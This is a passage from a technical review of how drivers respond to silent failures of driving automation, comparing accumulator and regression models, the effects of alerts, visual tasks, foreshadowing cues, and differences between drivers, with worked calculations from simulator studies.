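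Drivers braked sooner when the van braked harder, and much later when adaptive cruise control had failed than when they were using ordinary cruise control. The type of cruise control had the larger effect, accounting for 88% of the variance that other factors did not explain, compared with 29% for the van's deceleration. Drivers also responded faster to the second failure than to the first, while repetition made no significant difference with ordinary cruise control. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues suggest that after one failure, drivers expected another and prepared for it.

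The models predicted both main effects, but their predicted latencies were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too long. The gain of 2.7 had been fitted to the average latencies in five earlier simulator experiments, in which a vehicle overtook, cut in and then braked unexpectedly. The fit explained 77% of the variation between those averages, but five averages are a weak test. Drivers in the earlier experiments were also truly surprised, whereas those in the new one had already experienced several braking events before the first one analysed. Refitting raised the gain to 4.8, which shortens the latency in the worked example by 0.8 seconds.

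The prediction error matters when using the model in crash simulations. The equation gave the right pattern in a new situation, but the gain did not carry over. Drivers on real roads may meet only one silent failure in years of driving, so the gain from the earlier, more surprising events may describe them better than the gain of 4.8.

### Which account fits better

The researchers refitted the models only to the first of the two responses in each drive, because the second failure was less unexpected. From the drive with ordinary cruise control, they estimated a gain of 4.8, an m of 0.025 and a noise level of 0.16. They kept these values unchanged when applying the expected-looming account to the failures. For the lower-gain account, they estimated the gain again from the failure data and got 1.6.

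The expected-looming account depends on what a working system would have done, so the calculation assumes an idealised cruise control that always adjusts its speed to stay exactly 2.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. With m and the noise again set to zero, the accounts imply the following latencies in seconds.

| Van's deceleration | Ordinary cruise control | Failure, expected looming | Failure, lower gain | Seppelt and Lee's rule |
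|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s² | 2.95 | 4.17 | 4.64 | 5.39 |
| 3.5 m/s² | 2.73 | 3.91 | 4.29 | 4.96 |
| 4.0 m/s² | 2.56 | 3.70 | 4.02 | 4.62 |

Using the fitted value of m would add another 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to the accumulator latencies. A different cruise control would also change the second column, so the difference between the second and third columns should not count against either account.

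The expected-looming account predicts a delay of about 1.2 seconds without any parameter for automation. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues considered this its most striking result. The model predicted the average response to a failure from data in which no automation had failed, which the lower-gain account cannot do. Applying the lower-gain account to a new system requires failure data from that system, or a reason to think the gain will be the same.

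The lower-gain account nevertheless fitted the failure data better, with an Akaike information criterion (AIC) of 260.39 against 266.40 for the expected-looming account. AIC measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each estimated parameter, so lower is better. By the usual reading, a difference of 6 favours the lower-gain account by about 20 to 1. The lower-gain account has an extra parameter, but the penalty is meant to offset it, so the account's flexibility does not by itself explain the result.

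The difference seems to come mainly from the spread of the responses. Drivers' responses varied more after a failure than with ordinary cruise control, and the expected-looming account predicted too little variation. A lower gain gives more variation because A rises more slowly towards the threshold, so noise has longer to act and the same noise shifts the moment of crossing further. In the worked example, the standard deviation of the latency is roughly 0.5 seconds with the lower gain, 0.35 with expected looming and 0.3 with ordinary cruise control.

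Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues think their assumption of perfect knowledge put the expected-looming account at a disadvantage. Real drivers must differ in how hard and how soon they think the system will brake. Adding those differences to the model would spread out its predicted responses, but the account would then lose its advantage of needing no new parameters.

The effect of severity was only weak evidence against the lower-gain account. The delay caused by the failure did not depend significantly on the van's deceleration (p = 0.17), although the trend was in the direction that account predicts. As the deceleration rises from 3.0 to 4.0 m/s², the delay in the table falls from 1.69 to 1.46 seconds under a lower gain and from 1.22 to 1.15 seconds under expected looming. These predicted changes differ by about 0.16 seconds. Each deceleration had only about 16 drivers, whose latencies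 probably varied by several tenths of a second, so the experiment had little chance of detecting such a difference.

The drivers' questionnaire answers are also weaker evidence for the expected-looming account than they seem. More than half of the drivers mentioned the missing or inadequate braking, for example "I didn't feel or hear the car decelerate". But they answered after two failures and were asked what had first alarmed them, which invited answers about what the system had failed to do. A sleepy driver who eventually noticed the van could have given the same answer. Both accounts also include only what the driver sees, not what the driver feels or hears. And the nine drivers who noticed no failure still braked, so braking did not depend on recognising that the system had failed.

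The evidence for reduced arousal is also incomplete, because the researchers did not measure arousal. The first failure came after only a few minutes of driving with the system, which Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues say may have been too short for arousal to fall. A drop in gain from 4.8 to 1.6 means that the same looming counts for a third as much. It is hard to see how a few minutes of monitoring could reduce gain that much in an experiment where the van braked repeatedly.

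The gain of 1.6 may therefore reflect something other than arousal. If m and the noise are zero, tripling the threshold has the same effect on the average latency as dividing the gain by three. A driver who trusts the system might be fully alert but want more evidence before overruling it. Only the spread of responses could distinguish the two explanations, because with the noise unchanged, a higher threshold would produce less spread than a lower gain. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues did not test this possibility.

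Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues point out that their two accounts can both be true, since a driver may expect the system to brake and also be less alert. An experiment could separate the two effects by changing expectation and alertness one at a time. Drivers who learn that the system does not respond to a certain kind of vehicle should no longer show the delay caused by expected looming, however long they have been driving. Long uneventful drives should lengthen the delay caused by low arousal, even in drivers who know what the system will do. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues call for studies of people who have used such a system for a long time, particularly on real roads.

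The experiment probably underestimates the delay, because every driver had already practised braking for the van six times before using adaptive cruise control, and the van always braked where the road narrowed. However, the fixed order means that the delay could include some effect of having driven for longer. The model also leaves out steering responses.

### Later tests of accumulators

For Safe-D, a transport research centre funded by the US government, McDonald and colleagues fitted the same equation to braking in a simulator experiment on platoons, groups of cars that follow each other closely under automation. The automation failed silently for some drivers and with an alert for others. The researchers tried many combinations of values, and the predicted latencies came closest to the observed ones with a gain of 7.7, an m of −0.3 and a noise level of 0.5.

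They compared the accumulator with a lognormal model, in which reaction times follow a right-skewed distribution that does not depend on how the situation develops. The accumulator matched the data better, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.06 compared with 0.15 for the lognormal. This divergence measures how far a predicted distribution is from the observed one, and is zero for a perfect match.

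This result supports the idea that drivers respond to what they see, but it is less informative about silent failures because McDonald and colleagues do not report separate fits for silent and alerted failures. The negative m suggests that this matters, since it adds 0.3 to the evidence every second even without looming, so that a driver who saw nothing would brake after about 3.3 seconds on average. Because m represents all evidence other than looming, it could reflect the alert that some drivers heard, or the brake lights of the car ahead. The best gain was close to 8, the highest value the researchers tried, so the real optimum may be higher. They did not test whether drivers had expected the automation to brake.

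The lognormal is also a weak baseline, because it uses the same distribution for gentle and hard braking. Studies of manual driving have compared accumulators with stronger models. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 papers that apply accumulation models to traffic. In one of them, from 2018, accumulators fitted brake response times better than models with a looming threshold, but a multilevel regression, similar to the hierarchical model of steering, did better still. In a 2023 paper on car following, accumulation was better than a set of perceptual thresholds at predicting response times left out of the fit.

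An early version of the braking model, from 2014, performed well when the vehicle ahead was slowing down, but it predicted that drivers would brake earlier than they did behind a stationary one. This matters for silent failures because automation sometimes fails to detect stopped vehicles, and a gain estimated with a braking vehicle ahead may not be accurate for a stationary one.

Bontje and colleagues exclude studies of takeovers from automation, so their review cannot show how well accumulator models describe responses to silent failures. Most of the 28 papers they review did not test their models on new data, although Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues did predict the results of a new experiment before refitting. Most of the papers that estimated parameters pooled all participants, and the 2019 model was also fitted to pooled data. A pooled fit treats differences between drivers as noise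 within each driver, so the fitted noise of 0.16 does not measure how much one person's braking would vary. Twenty-three of the 28 papers share an author with the review.

Some evidence from real roads fits the idea that drivers respond to a discrepancy. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied people driving with Level 2 systems. They fitted a formula for human braking to 822 recordings of drivers who had just taken over behind another car, then used it to calculate how much looming there would have been at each moment if a person had been braking for the past second.

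For every 0.01 per second by which the actual looming exceeded this, the odds of the automation disengaging in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%, after allowing for the amount of looming itself. This estimate comes from 1,887 episodes in which a car was closing on the one ahead, 308 of which ended in a disengagement.

The extra looming improved predictions only slightly, raising the area under the curve (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) from 0.756 to 0.765. Wang and Zhou also warn that their measure does not capture what a particular driver expects. It compares the car with a human who is braking, while the expected-looming account compares the car with a working cruise control. A driver may intervene because the car is braking later than they would, without thinking that anything has failed.

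Newer takeover models mostly address other situations. *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fits an accumulator to responses to an audible takeover request, so its timing starts when the driver already knows that action is needed. Other work uses active inference, a mathematical theory related to predictive processing in which people act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they perceive. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* adds evidence accumulation to such a model and simulates three kinds of collision avoidance. A 2022 paper by Wei, McDonald and colleagues, listed among the results of Safe-D's *Enhancing Automated Vehicle Safety Through Testing with Realistic Driver Models*, applied active inference to automation failures.

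## How the situation changes response time

Severity has a large effect on response latency. In the steering experiment of Mole and colleagues, drivers took over 0.64 seconds later for each extra second of time budget. Other features of the situation act on top of severity, and each can enter a regression in three places. Suppose X is 1 when a factor is present, for example when the driver is doing a visual task, and 0 when it is absent. For a failure with a time budget of F seconds,

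average latency = b0 + bF·F + bX·X + bFX·F·X

ln(spread) = a0 + aF·ln F + aX·X

These are the steering equations with X in place of the memory task, rewritten for latency instead of safety margin, so a positive bX now means a slower response. As before, bFX lets the effect depend on the time budget, and aX changes the spread. A factor with a bX of 0.1 and an aX of 0.4 would slow the average response by only a tenth of a second, but it would multiply the standard deviation by 1.5 and make the slowest responses much slower. Most takeover experiments estimate only the average, so a factor's effect on the spread has to be estimated from the standard deviations or standard errors they report.

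### The missing alert

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers took over sooner when a sound or vibration prompted them. Many of those drivers were allowed to look away from the road, so a supervising driver who is already watching it should gain less from an alert. *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence* (Alambeigi and McDonald, 2023) tested how much less. McDonald and colleagues describe the same experiment in their report on platoons and fitted their accumulator model to its braking data.

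The 64 drivers, half of them women, were 19 to 65 years old and had never used driving automation. In a simulator, a Level 2 system drove them at 65 mph in a line of three vehicles, one second apart. After five miles, the car ahead either braked or changed lanes, revealing a stalled car. In the critical versions of these events, the car ahead braked at 5 m/s² or the stalled car appeared 5 seconds from collision. In the milder versions, the figures were 2 m/s² and 10 seconds. By the formula used earlier for the braking van, a driver who did nothing would collide about 3.4 seconds after the car ahead began braking in the critical version and 5.4 seconds after in the milder one.

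Every driver experienced all four events, each in a separate drive. One group got a sound and a visual message as each event began, and the other group got no alert.

Drivers responded much faster in the critical events (p < 0.001 in both scenarios). Median latency was longer without the alert in all four events, but McDonald and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant. In a later Bayesian analysis, Alambeigi and McDonald also found that silent failures lengthened takeover time, by an amount they call practically low. The two findings are compatible because a small delay can be real without being statistically significant.

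Alambeigi and McDonald conclude that criticality mattered more than the alert, which is partly a result of their experiment's design. The critical events were far more severe than the mild ones, with half the time to collision or two and a half times the braking, so they should have produced a large difference. Each driver also met both levels of criticality, so the comparison cancelled out differences in how quickly drivers generally respond. The alert was compared between two groups of drivers, and any difference between the groups adds to the uncertainty. Because nobody drove both with and without the alert, a hierarchical model of these data can give each driver their own coefficient for criticality but not for the alert.

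The alert mattered more after the takeover. Drivers who had no alert came closer to a collision, as measured by minimum time to collision, and accelerated or braked harder. Alambeigi and McDonald consider these effects large enough to matter for safety. They also found that the alert's effect on control after takeover differed between critical and mild events, and they conclude that the lack of an alert plays a substantial part in critical takeovers by leading to unsafe manoeuvres.

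A small delay can do this because a critical event leaves little room. In an invented example, the missing alert delays the start of braking by 0.3 seconds, from 1.5 seconds to 1.8. To stop behind the car that brakes at 5 m/s², the driver must now brake steadily at 6.9 m/s² instead of 6.0. Behind the car that brakes at 2 m/s², the same delay raises the necessary braking only from 2.1 to 2.2 m/s². A regression that predicts the quality of the manoeuvre therefore needs an interaction term for the alert and criticality, even if a regression that predicts latency does not.

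McDonald and colleagues call their results a best case for silent failures because they had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused on the drive. They also excluded 11 of the 256 drives for ending in crashes, which may have removed some of the slowest responses. However, the training could have exaggerated the delay. All the drivers had learned that the system would ask them to intervene when it reached a limit, and had practised responding, so those in the silent group may have been waiting for a request.

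The latency models explained only 21% of the variance when a stalled car appeared and 35% when the car ahead braked. They also assume the same spread in every condition, so they can't show whether responses vary more when the automation fails without warning.

### Visual secondary tasks

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) studied failures of steering and speed control in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns after silent automation* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks). Thirty drivers sat in a moving-base simulator, with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, while a Level 2 system drove at 70 mph along a motorway. In each of two drives, the system switched off silently six times, three times on bends and three times on straights. Each time, it turned the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees, which made the car drift slightly. The only other sign was a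 change in a status display on the dashboard.

In both drives, participants read aloud words on signs beside the motorway, which kept them looking at the road. In one drive, they also had to find and touch the upward-pointing arrow in a grid on a centre-console screen as often as they could.

| | Road signs only | Road signs and arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Average latency | 1.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Standard deviation of drivers' averages | about 0.4 s | about 1.2 s |
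| Lane excursions | 15 | 35 |
| Share of looks at the road ahead, 10 s before failure | 75% | 34% |
| Average length of a look at the road, 2 s after failure | 1.69 s | 1.01 s |

(The sentence in the paper that gives the two latencies has them the wrong way round, as the rest of the paper makes clear. The standard deviations are calculated from the published standard errors.)

The drivers took back control after all 360 failures. The arrows task delayed them by 0.69 seconds on average and nearly tripled the differences between drivers. In a hierarchical model, the coefficient for the visual task would therefore vary a lot from person to person. In the eye-tracking data, drivers doing the arrows task also differed more in how often they switched their gaze, which Louw and colleagues take as a sign that they coped with the task in different ways.

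The delay is close to the one in requested takeovers. For those, Louw and colleagues quote averages from the Zhang meta-analysis of 3.12 seconds with a task that occupies the eyes and hands and 2.54 seconds with no task, a difference of 0.58 seconds. But drivers without a task responded much faster to the silent failures, so the visual task lengthened responses by 46% there, compared with 23% in requested takeovers. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in many ways. Touching the screen could also have caused some of the delay. In their review of takeover experiments, McDonald and colleagues found that holding a device clearly lengthens takeover times, whereas tasks without a handheld device add little or nothing.

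Drivers responded sooner on bends (1.52 seconds) than on straights (2.41 seconds), yet 32 of the 50 excursions began on bends. Louw and colleagues suggest that a steering failure on a bend alerts drivers sooner, because the car visibly stops following the road, but takes more effort to correct. The bends had a radius of 1,000 metres. If a car ran straight on at 70 mph from the middle of a standard 3.65-metre motorway lane, its centre would reach the line after about 1.9 seconds, 0.4 seconds after the average driver responded. A regression that includes the time budget would probably account for most of the effect of curvature.

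The visual task delayed drivers by a similar amount on bends and straights, so the effects of the task and the bend add up. Louw and colleagues expect slower responses on real roads, where drivers have no reason to anticipate a failure. They had told participants that the automation would fail, and response times fell from the first failure to the third. But they also note that real danger might make drivers more alert, and that carmakers increasingly require hands on the wheel.

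### Where the driver is looking

A regression with a yes/no term for a visual task gives the average delay the task causes. The delay on a particular occasion depends on where the driver is looking when the evidence appears. Accumulator models can represent this by weakening or stopping the accumulation while the driver looks away. McDonald and colleagues describe a model of this kind, by Gustav Markkula and others, for drivers of partly automated cars.

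In the braking example from the previous section, a driver with a gain of 4.8 brakes after 2.7 seconds if they watch the van throughout. If the driver looks away for the first 2 seconds, and nothing accumulates during that time, they brake after 3.3 seconds. If the same 2-second glance begins 1.5 seconds after the van starts to brake, they brake after 4.0 seconds. Looming is weak at first and then grows quickly, so the driver misses much more of it during the later glance.

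Glances therefore affect both the average response time and its spread, since a failure can begin at any point in a driver's pattern of looking back and forth. A yes/no term for whether the driver was looking away when the failure began would have the same value for the 2.7-second and 4.0-second responses. The calculation assumes that a driver who looks back doesn't notice how much closer the van has come. A driver who does notice would brake sooner.

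McDonald and colleagues studied drivers' glances in 286 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, a large American project that recorded ordinary people driving their own cars. These people drove manually, so the events show how glances affect emergency responses but not how automation changes glances. The driver only braked in 249 events and also steered in the other 37. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether the driver would only brake or also steer. They did not model response time.

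The researchers first decided when the driver could have noticed the threat. If the driver was looking ahead, this was when looming reached 0.1 per second, which corresponds to a time to collision of 10 seconds. If the driver was looking away at that moment, it was when their eyes returned to the road. The researchers then measured how much accuracy the model lost when they removed each piece of information.

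| Information removed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Time to collision when the driver reacted | 19.3% |
| Time to collision when the driver could first notice | 18.1% |
| Whether there was room to steer away | 12.2% |
| How long the driver had been watching before that | 9.8% |
| Length of the last glance | 8.4% |
| Angle of the last glance from straight ahead | 7.9% |

In the example decision tree, drivers steered if they had been watching for at least a second, had plenty of time and had a free lane beside them. When they reacted with less than about 4 seconds left, they tended only to brake, even if there was room to steer. A driver who glances away for a long time may therefore lose the chance to steer as well as time to respond. Some drivers whose last glance was far to the side also steered, and the researchers think these drivers may have been checking their blind spot before changing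 lanes.

The reported accuracy of 95.86% is probably too high. The model had few steering events to learn from, so the researchers duplicated some at random, and they used 30% of the data for testing. An accuracy of 95.86% matches 139 correct predictions out of 145, but 30% of 286 is only 86. The test data therefore seem to have included duplicates of events that were probably also in the training data. The ranking of the six pieces of information is also uncertain because there were so few steering events, and McDonald and colleagues warn that the sample was small.

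### Failures that the road foreshadows

Drivers can anticipate some failures from the road ahead. For example, a driver who knows that lane keeping can fail where a turning lane splits off can expect a failure when approaching that kind of junction. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, compared these predictable failures with ones that had no such cues.

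The 36 drivers were aged 25 to 30 and new to this kind of automation. They learned its limits from slides, answered a quiz on them and experienced one failure of each type during practice. In the foreshadowed failure, the car followed the line at the edge of the road into a right-turn lane at a junction. A road sign stood 184 metres before the junction, about 8 seconds away at 50 mph. In the other failure, the car veered off a straight road for no visible reason. Throughout the drive, participants could earn money by matching phrases on a tablet. Each driver experienced both types of failure with and without a display that warned of them. The failures without the display were silent.

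Drivers put their hands on the wheel 1.85 seconds sooner when the failure was foreshadowed (95% interval 1.14 to 2.55). But most then waited until the car began to go wrong, and Hopkins found no significant difference in takeover time. She suggests they waited because they knew from practice that the failure could not cause a crash.

The averages still suggest a difference. Hopkins divided the drivers into two groups, which tried different warning displays in their other drives. The table gives each group's average latency without a display, with the standard deviation in brackets. Latencies are negative for drivers who took over before the failure.

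| Display in the other drives | Foreshadowed failure | Unforeshadowed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | 0.82 s (0.53) | 1.20 s (0.22) |
| Continuous reliability display | 0.26 s (1.46) | 1.22 s (0.42) |

Both groups took over sooner when the failure was foreshadowed, by 0.4 and 1.0 seconds, and their response times were two to three and a half times as spread out. Some drivers acted on what they saw coming, and others responded only after the automation failed. The wider spread makes a difference in the averages harder to detect, which may be why the difference was not statistically significant. A regression that covers both types of failure needs a separate spread for each, and Hopkins's model allowed for this.

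A later paper from the same laboratory, *Driver Takeover Performance and Monitoring Behavior with Driving Automation* (DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez, 2020), did find a difference in takeover time. Its 18 drivers put their hands on the wheel 0.62 seconds sooner and took over 0.51 seconds sooner when they could foresee the failure. They also spent more time looking at the road beforehand and less looking at the secondary task. Hopkins likewise found that drivers used the secondary task 36% less before a foreseeable failure.

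A 2017 experiment by Dogan and others, summarised by DeGuzman and Donmez (2020) in *Automated Vehicles*, provides contrary evidence. Drivers knew that the system would stop working above 50 km/h. They checked the speedometer more often as they approached that speed, but they took over no sooner than when the system failed unexpectedly at 30 km/h. Hopkins's explanation is that looking down at the dashboard cancelled out the benefit of expecting the failure. A hint may therefore help more when it is on the road, where the driver needs to look anyway.

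The Toronto experiments do not isolate the effect of foreshadowing, because the two failures also differed in other ways. One took place at a junction and the other on an open road, and Hopkins matched their severity by eye. Some of the difference in response time could come from how quickly the car's error became visible.

The same laboratory also tested an alert that came 6 seconds before the failure. DeGuzman and Donmez report that drivers took control 0.81 seconds sooner with it, whether or not they could have foreseen the failure. In the platoon experiment, the alert sounded only when the event began and made little difference to response time. The early alert made drivers look at the road more only when nothing else foreshadowed the failure, apparently because they were already looking before foreseeable failures.

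### Traffic, weather and visibility

The review by McDonald and colleagues also found that takeovers are slower in dense traffic, in bad weather and when other vehicles block the way out. They attribute part of the delay to harder decisions, since a driver has to find a gap before steering into it. Most of the evidence comes from takeovers that the car requested.

Road conditions may matter less when the car asks for help, because the driver does not need to detect the problem. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers in a Level 3 simulation took 3.12 seconds to react on average, with a standard deviation of 0.62. Visibility, the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's change of speed had no significant effect on reaction time, although the last two did affect how long drivers needed to regain control. Poor visibility should slow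 drivers' responses more in a silent failure, because the driver has to see that something is wrong.

### The dispute over mental load

Researchers disagree about how purely mental tasks, such as a hands-free phone conversation, affect response time. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found that auditory tasks had almost no effect on how quickly drivers responded to a takeover request. In the steering experiment, the auditory memory task delayed takeovers by 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. In 2017, Johan Engström and colleagues proposed the cognitive control hypothesis, according to which mental load harms tasks that need deliberate attention but not those a person has practised until they are automatic.

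The findings may not conflict. The pooled experiments differ widely in time budget, alert and other respects, so a delay of 0.15 seconds would be very hard to detect in them. The steering experiment, by contrast, compared the same drivers in the same failures with and without the task.

If load has no effect on requested takeovers, there are two possible reasons why it affected responses in the steering experiment. Load may slow drivers in detecting a problem, which they don't need to do when they get a request. Or, as Engström's hypothesis implies, drivers may not yet be able to catch a silent failure automatically because the task is unfamiliar. The memory task's small effect could also fit this hypothesis, because the drivers had plenty of practice at catching failures. The hypothesis would then predict a larger delay on the road, where silent failures are rare.

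The two explanations imply different effects of practice. If load slows detection, the delay should persist however many failures a driver has met, and an alert should remove it. If the hypothesis is right, the delay should shrink as catching failures becomes routine. The steering experiment allows only a weak check, because each driver did all the memory trials either first or last, so comparing early and late delays means comparing two groups of nine or ten people.

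A decisive experiment would vary the alert, the memory task and the amount of practice together. Measuring how an alert changes the delay caused by the memory task is feasible. One driver's responses to a failure with a time budget of 4.68 seconds have a standard deviation of about 0.37 seconds. If alerted responses vary as much, estimating the change in delay to a standard error of 0.05 seconds takes about 220 responses in each of four conditions (with and without the alert, and with and without the memory task). Twenty drivers could provide these in 11 trials each per condition, if the memory task delays them all about equally.

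Testing the effect of practice is much harder, because a driver can experience a first silent failure only once. Collecting 220 unpractised responses in each of the four conditions would therefore require 880 drivers.

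## Differences between drivers and within one driver

Knowing who is driving helps to predict differences between drivers but not how one driver's responses vary, so a model has to treat the two separately.

### Estimating a driver from a few trials

Suppose a driver takes control 3.2 seconds after a failure with a time budget of 4 seconds, while the average driver in the steering model of Mole and colleagues takes 2.23 seconds. This driver may be slow, or may just have had one slow response. A hierarchical model combines the driver's own response with those of other drivers, so it predicts a time between 2.23 and 3.2 seconds for the next such failure. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

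For a single average the calculation is short. Let T be the standard deviation of drivers' true averages, s the standard deviation of one driver's responses, and n the number of trials:

weight on the driver's own average = T² / (T² + s²/n)

The estimate for each driver is a weighted average of the driver's own record and the population average. The driver's own record gets more weight when drivers differ a lot, when each driver is consistent and when there are many trials.

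For this budget, the published coefficients give a T of about 0.43 seconds, if drivers' starting levels and slopes vary independently, and an s of about 0.32. With those values, the model would give the following results for a driver whose recorded responses average 3.2 seconds.

| Trials seen | Weight on own average | Estimated average | Uncertainty about that average | Spread of the next response |
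|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.23 s | 0.43 s | 0.54 s |
| 1 | 0.65 | 2.86 s | 0.26 s | 0.41 s |
| 2 | 0.79 | 2.99 s | 0.20 s | 0.38 s |
| 6 | 0.92 | 3.12 s | 0.13 s | 0.34 s |

The top row is the prediction for a driver the model has no data on. Its spread combines the variation between drivers and within one driver (√(0.43² + 0.32²) = 0.54 seconds). One trial from the driver reduces that spread by about a quarter. After six trials, more data can reduce it only slightly, because the driver's own inconsistency of 0.32 seconds remains.

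Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average across drivers, but it underestimates slow drivers' response times until the data include several of their responses, which is a problem for safety work.

Mole and colleagues' model pools all seven coefficients jointly across drivers, so a driver's responses to severe failures also inform the estimate for mild ones. Each driver did 96 trials with the memory task and 96 without, so pooling probably shifted the estimates of their average timing only slightly towards the population average. It should have had a stronger effect on the coefficients that describe a driver's consistency, because a standard deviation takes many more trials to estimate than an average. On the road, a driver may experience one silent failure or none, so the prediction for that driver would be based mostly on population data.

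### How much the drivers differed

The steering model estimates the standard deviation between drivers for every coefficient.

| Coefficient | Population average | Standard deviation between drivers | 95% interval for that deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0, starting level of the margin | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| bF, margin per second of budget | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| bL, memory task | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
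| bFL, memory task and budget | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| a0, starting level of the log spread | −2.47 | 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.59 |
| aF, growth of the spread with budget | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| aL, memory task and log spread | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.26 |

A driver who is one standard deviation low on the severity slope and average in everything else has a slope of 0.26. In a failure with a 4-second budget, this driver's margin is 0.33 + 0.26 × 4 = 1.37 seconds and the latency is 2.63 seconds. A driver one standard deviation high has a slope of 0.46, a margin of 2.17 seconds and a latency of 1.83 seconds, which is 0.8 seconds shorter. Each driver's own responses have a standard deviation of 0.32 seconds, so the slower driver would still respond sooner than the faster one about one time in 25.

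Drivers also differed in consistency. A difference of one standard deviation in a0 multiplies or divides the spread of a driver's response times by 1.39. At the 4-second budget, this gives response times a standard deviation of 0.45 seconds for an erratic driver and 0.23 seconds for a steady one.

The memory task delays the average driver by only 0.14 seconds at a 4-second time budget, but its effect varies widely between drivers. If the task's two timing coefficients vary independently, the delay has a standard deviation between drivers of about 0.3 seconds. By that rough calculation, a third of drivers would take over sooner with the task, and about a tenth would take over more than half a second later. An experiment on mental load therefore needs many drivers as well as many trials.

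Mole and colleagues attribute about 61% of the spread in their predictions to variation within drivers, 35% to variation between them, and 3% to uncertainty in estimating the coefficients. These are shares of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which averaged 0.30 when drivers were only supervising. At the 4-second budget, the average driver's own standard deviation is 18% of the average margin, and 0.18 is about 60% of 0.30. So roughly 61% of the spread would remain even if a modeller knew the driver exactly.

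The split looks different when measured by variance, the square of the standard deviation. Variances of independent sources add up, unlike standard deviations. In the pooling example, the within-driver variance (0.32²) is only about 35% of the total (0.54²), so most of the variance lies between drivers. Whether most of the variation is within drivers therefore depends on the measure. Either way, perfect knowledge of a driver would narrow the prediction by about 40%.

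All of these figures come from 19 people. The interval for the standard deviation of the slope runs from 0.07 to 0.14, so the gap of 0.8 seconds in the worked example could be as small as 0.56 or as large as 1.12. Mole and colleagues warn that estimates from small samples can understate variation between people or depend on the prior, the range of values the analyst assumes beforehand. Changing the width of the prior barely affected the shares, but they still treat the absolute sizes as approximate.

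The participants were young volunteers from one university, who probably differ less from each other than drivers in general do. Each did the experiment in about an hour, whereas a driver's responses on the road vary over months with tiredness, mood and distraction. Differences between drivers and within one driver are probably both larger on the road, but nobody knows which would increase more.

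### What an alert hides

The steering model shows that drivers differ, but not why. Many researchers have looked for traits that predict takeover, but mostly in experiments where an alert tells the driver to take over. The alert removes most of the need to notice the problem. A trait that affects how closely people watch, or how much evidence they want before overruling the car, could matter a great deal in a silent failure but hardly at all after an alert.

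The steering data suggest that much of the difference between drivers lies in noticing and deciding. The two drivers in the example are 0.45 seconds apart in the most severe repeated failure and 1.9 seconds apart in the mildest, whereas the gap would be the same in every failure if they differed only in how fast they move. The kind of takeover studied therefore matters when interpreting the evidence for each trait below.

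### Age, driving experience and familiarity

In *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024), a simulator study of partially automated driving, 42 drivers with an average age of 65.5 took over later than 40 drivers with an average age of 37.2. The older group also accelerated, braked or swerved harder and kept their lane less steadily, although they were less drowsy and spent less time looking at other tasks. The abstract does not state whether the car alerted the drivers, so the older group may have been slower to notice the hazard or slower to respond to it.

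Age has a weak effect on requested takeovers. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) review the evidence in *Highly automated driving* and report that age explained only a small part of the variance in two meta-analyses, while individual studies disagreed. The steering experiment cannot clarify the effect of age because its oldest participant was 32.

The evidence on driving experience also comes from requested takeovers. According to the same review, experienced drivers are about as quick as novices to take over, but they consistently handle the car better afterwards. Experience may well help more in a silent failure, if it teaches drivers to recognise when the car is about to leave its lane. The reviewed studies could not show this because an alert told the drivers that something was wrong.

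Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, tested 13 driver characteristics, including age, gender, distance driven, trust, driving skill and four styles of taking over. Fifty-seven drivers each received nine takeover requests, always 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash site, in three levels of traffic and with three memory tasks. A machine-learning model given all 13 characteristics explained about 1% of the variance in 479 takeover times.

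The researchers split the takeovers at random, so the same driver could appear in both the training and test data. That should have made driver characteristics more predictive, since 13 of them together come close to identifying a person, but they still explained almost nothing. This is consistent with alerts removing much of the difference between drivers, although variation in the traffic and tasks could also have hidden it.

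One other measure, perceived spare capacity, did better. It is the difference between two ratings that drivers gave after each takeover, one of how demanding it had been and one of how capable they had felt. It explained 13% of the variance alone and 14% together with the characteristics. Liang and colleagues conclude that monitoring a driver's mental state may be more useful than profiling the driver. But drivers gave the ratings after they had responded, and a slow, hurried takeover is likely to feel demanding, so the ratings may partly be a result of the takeover time they are supposed to predict.

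The evidence on familiarity with automation comes from situations closer to silent failures than the evidence on driving experience does. In *Learning from experience*, Larsson, Kircher and Andersson Hultgren studied how drivers respond when another car cuts in, which the driver can see directly. Ten of the 31 participants were new to adaptive cruise control and 21 had used it before. Both groups responded more slowly with automation than when driving manually, but automation slowed the experienced users less. Because the groups were small and participants were not randomly assigned to them, the difference could reflect the kind of person who buys a car with adaptive cruise control.

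### Trust

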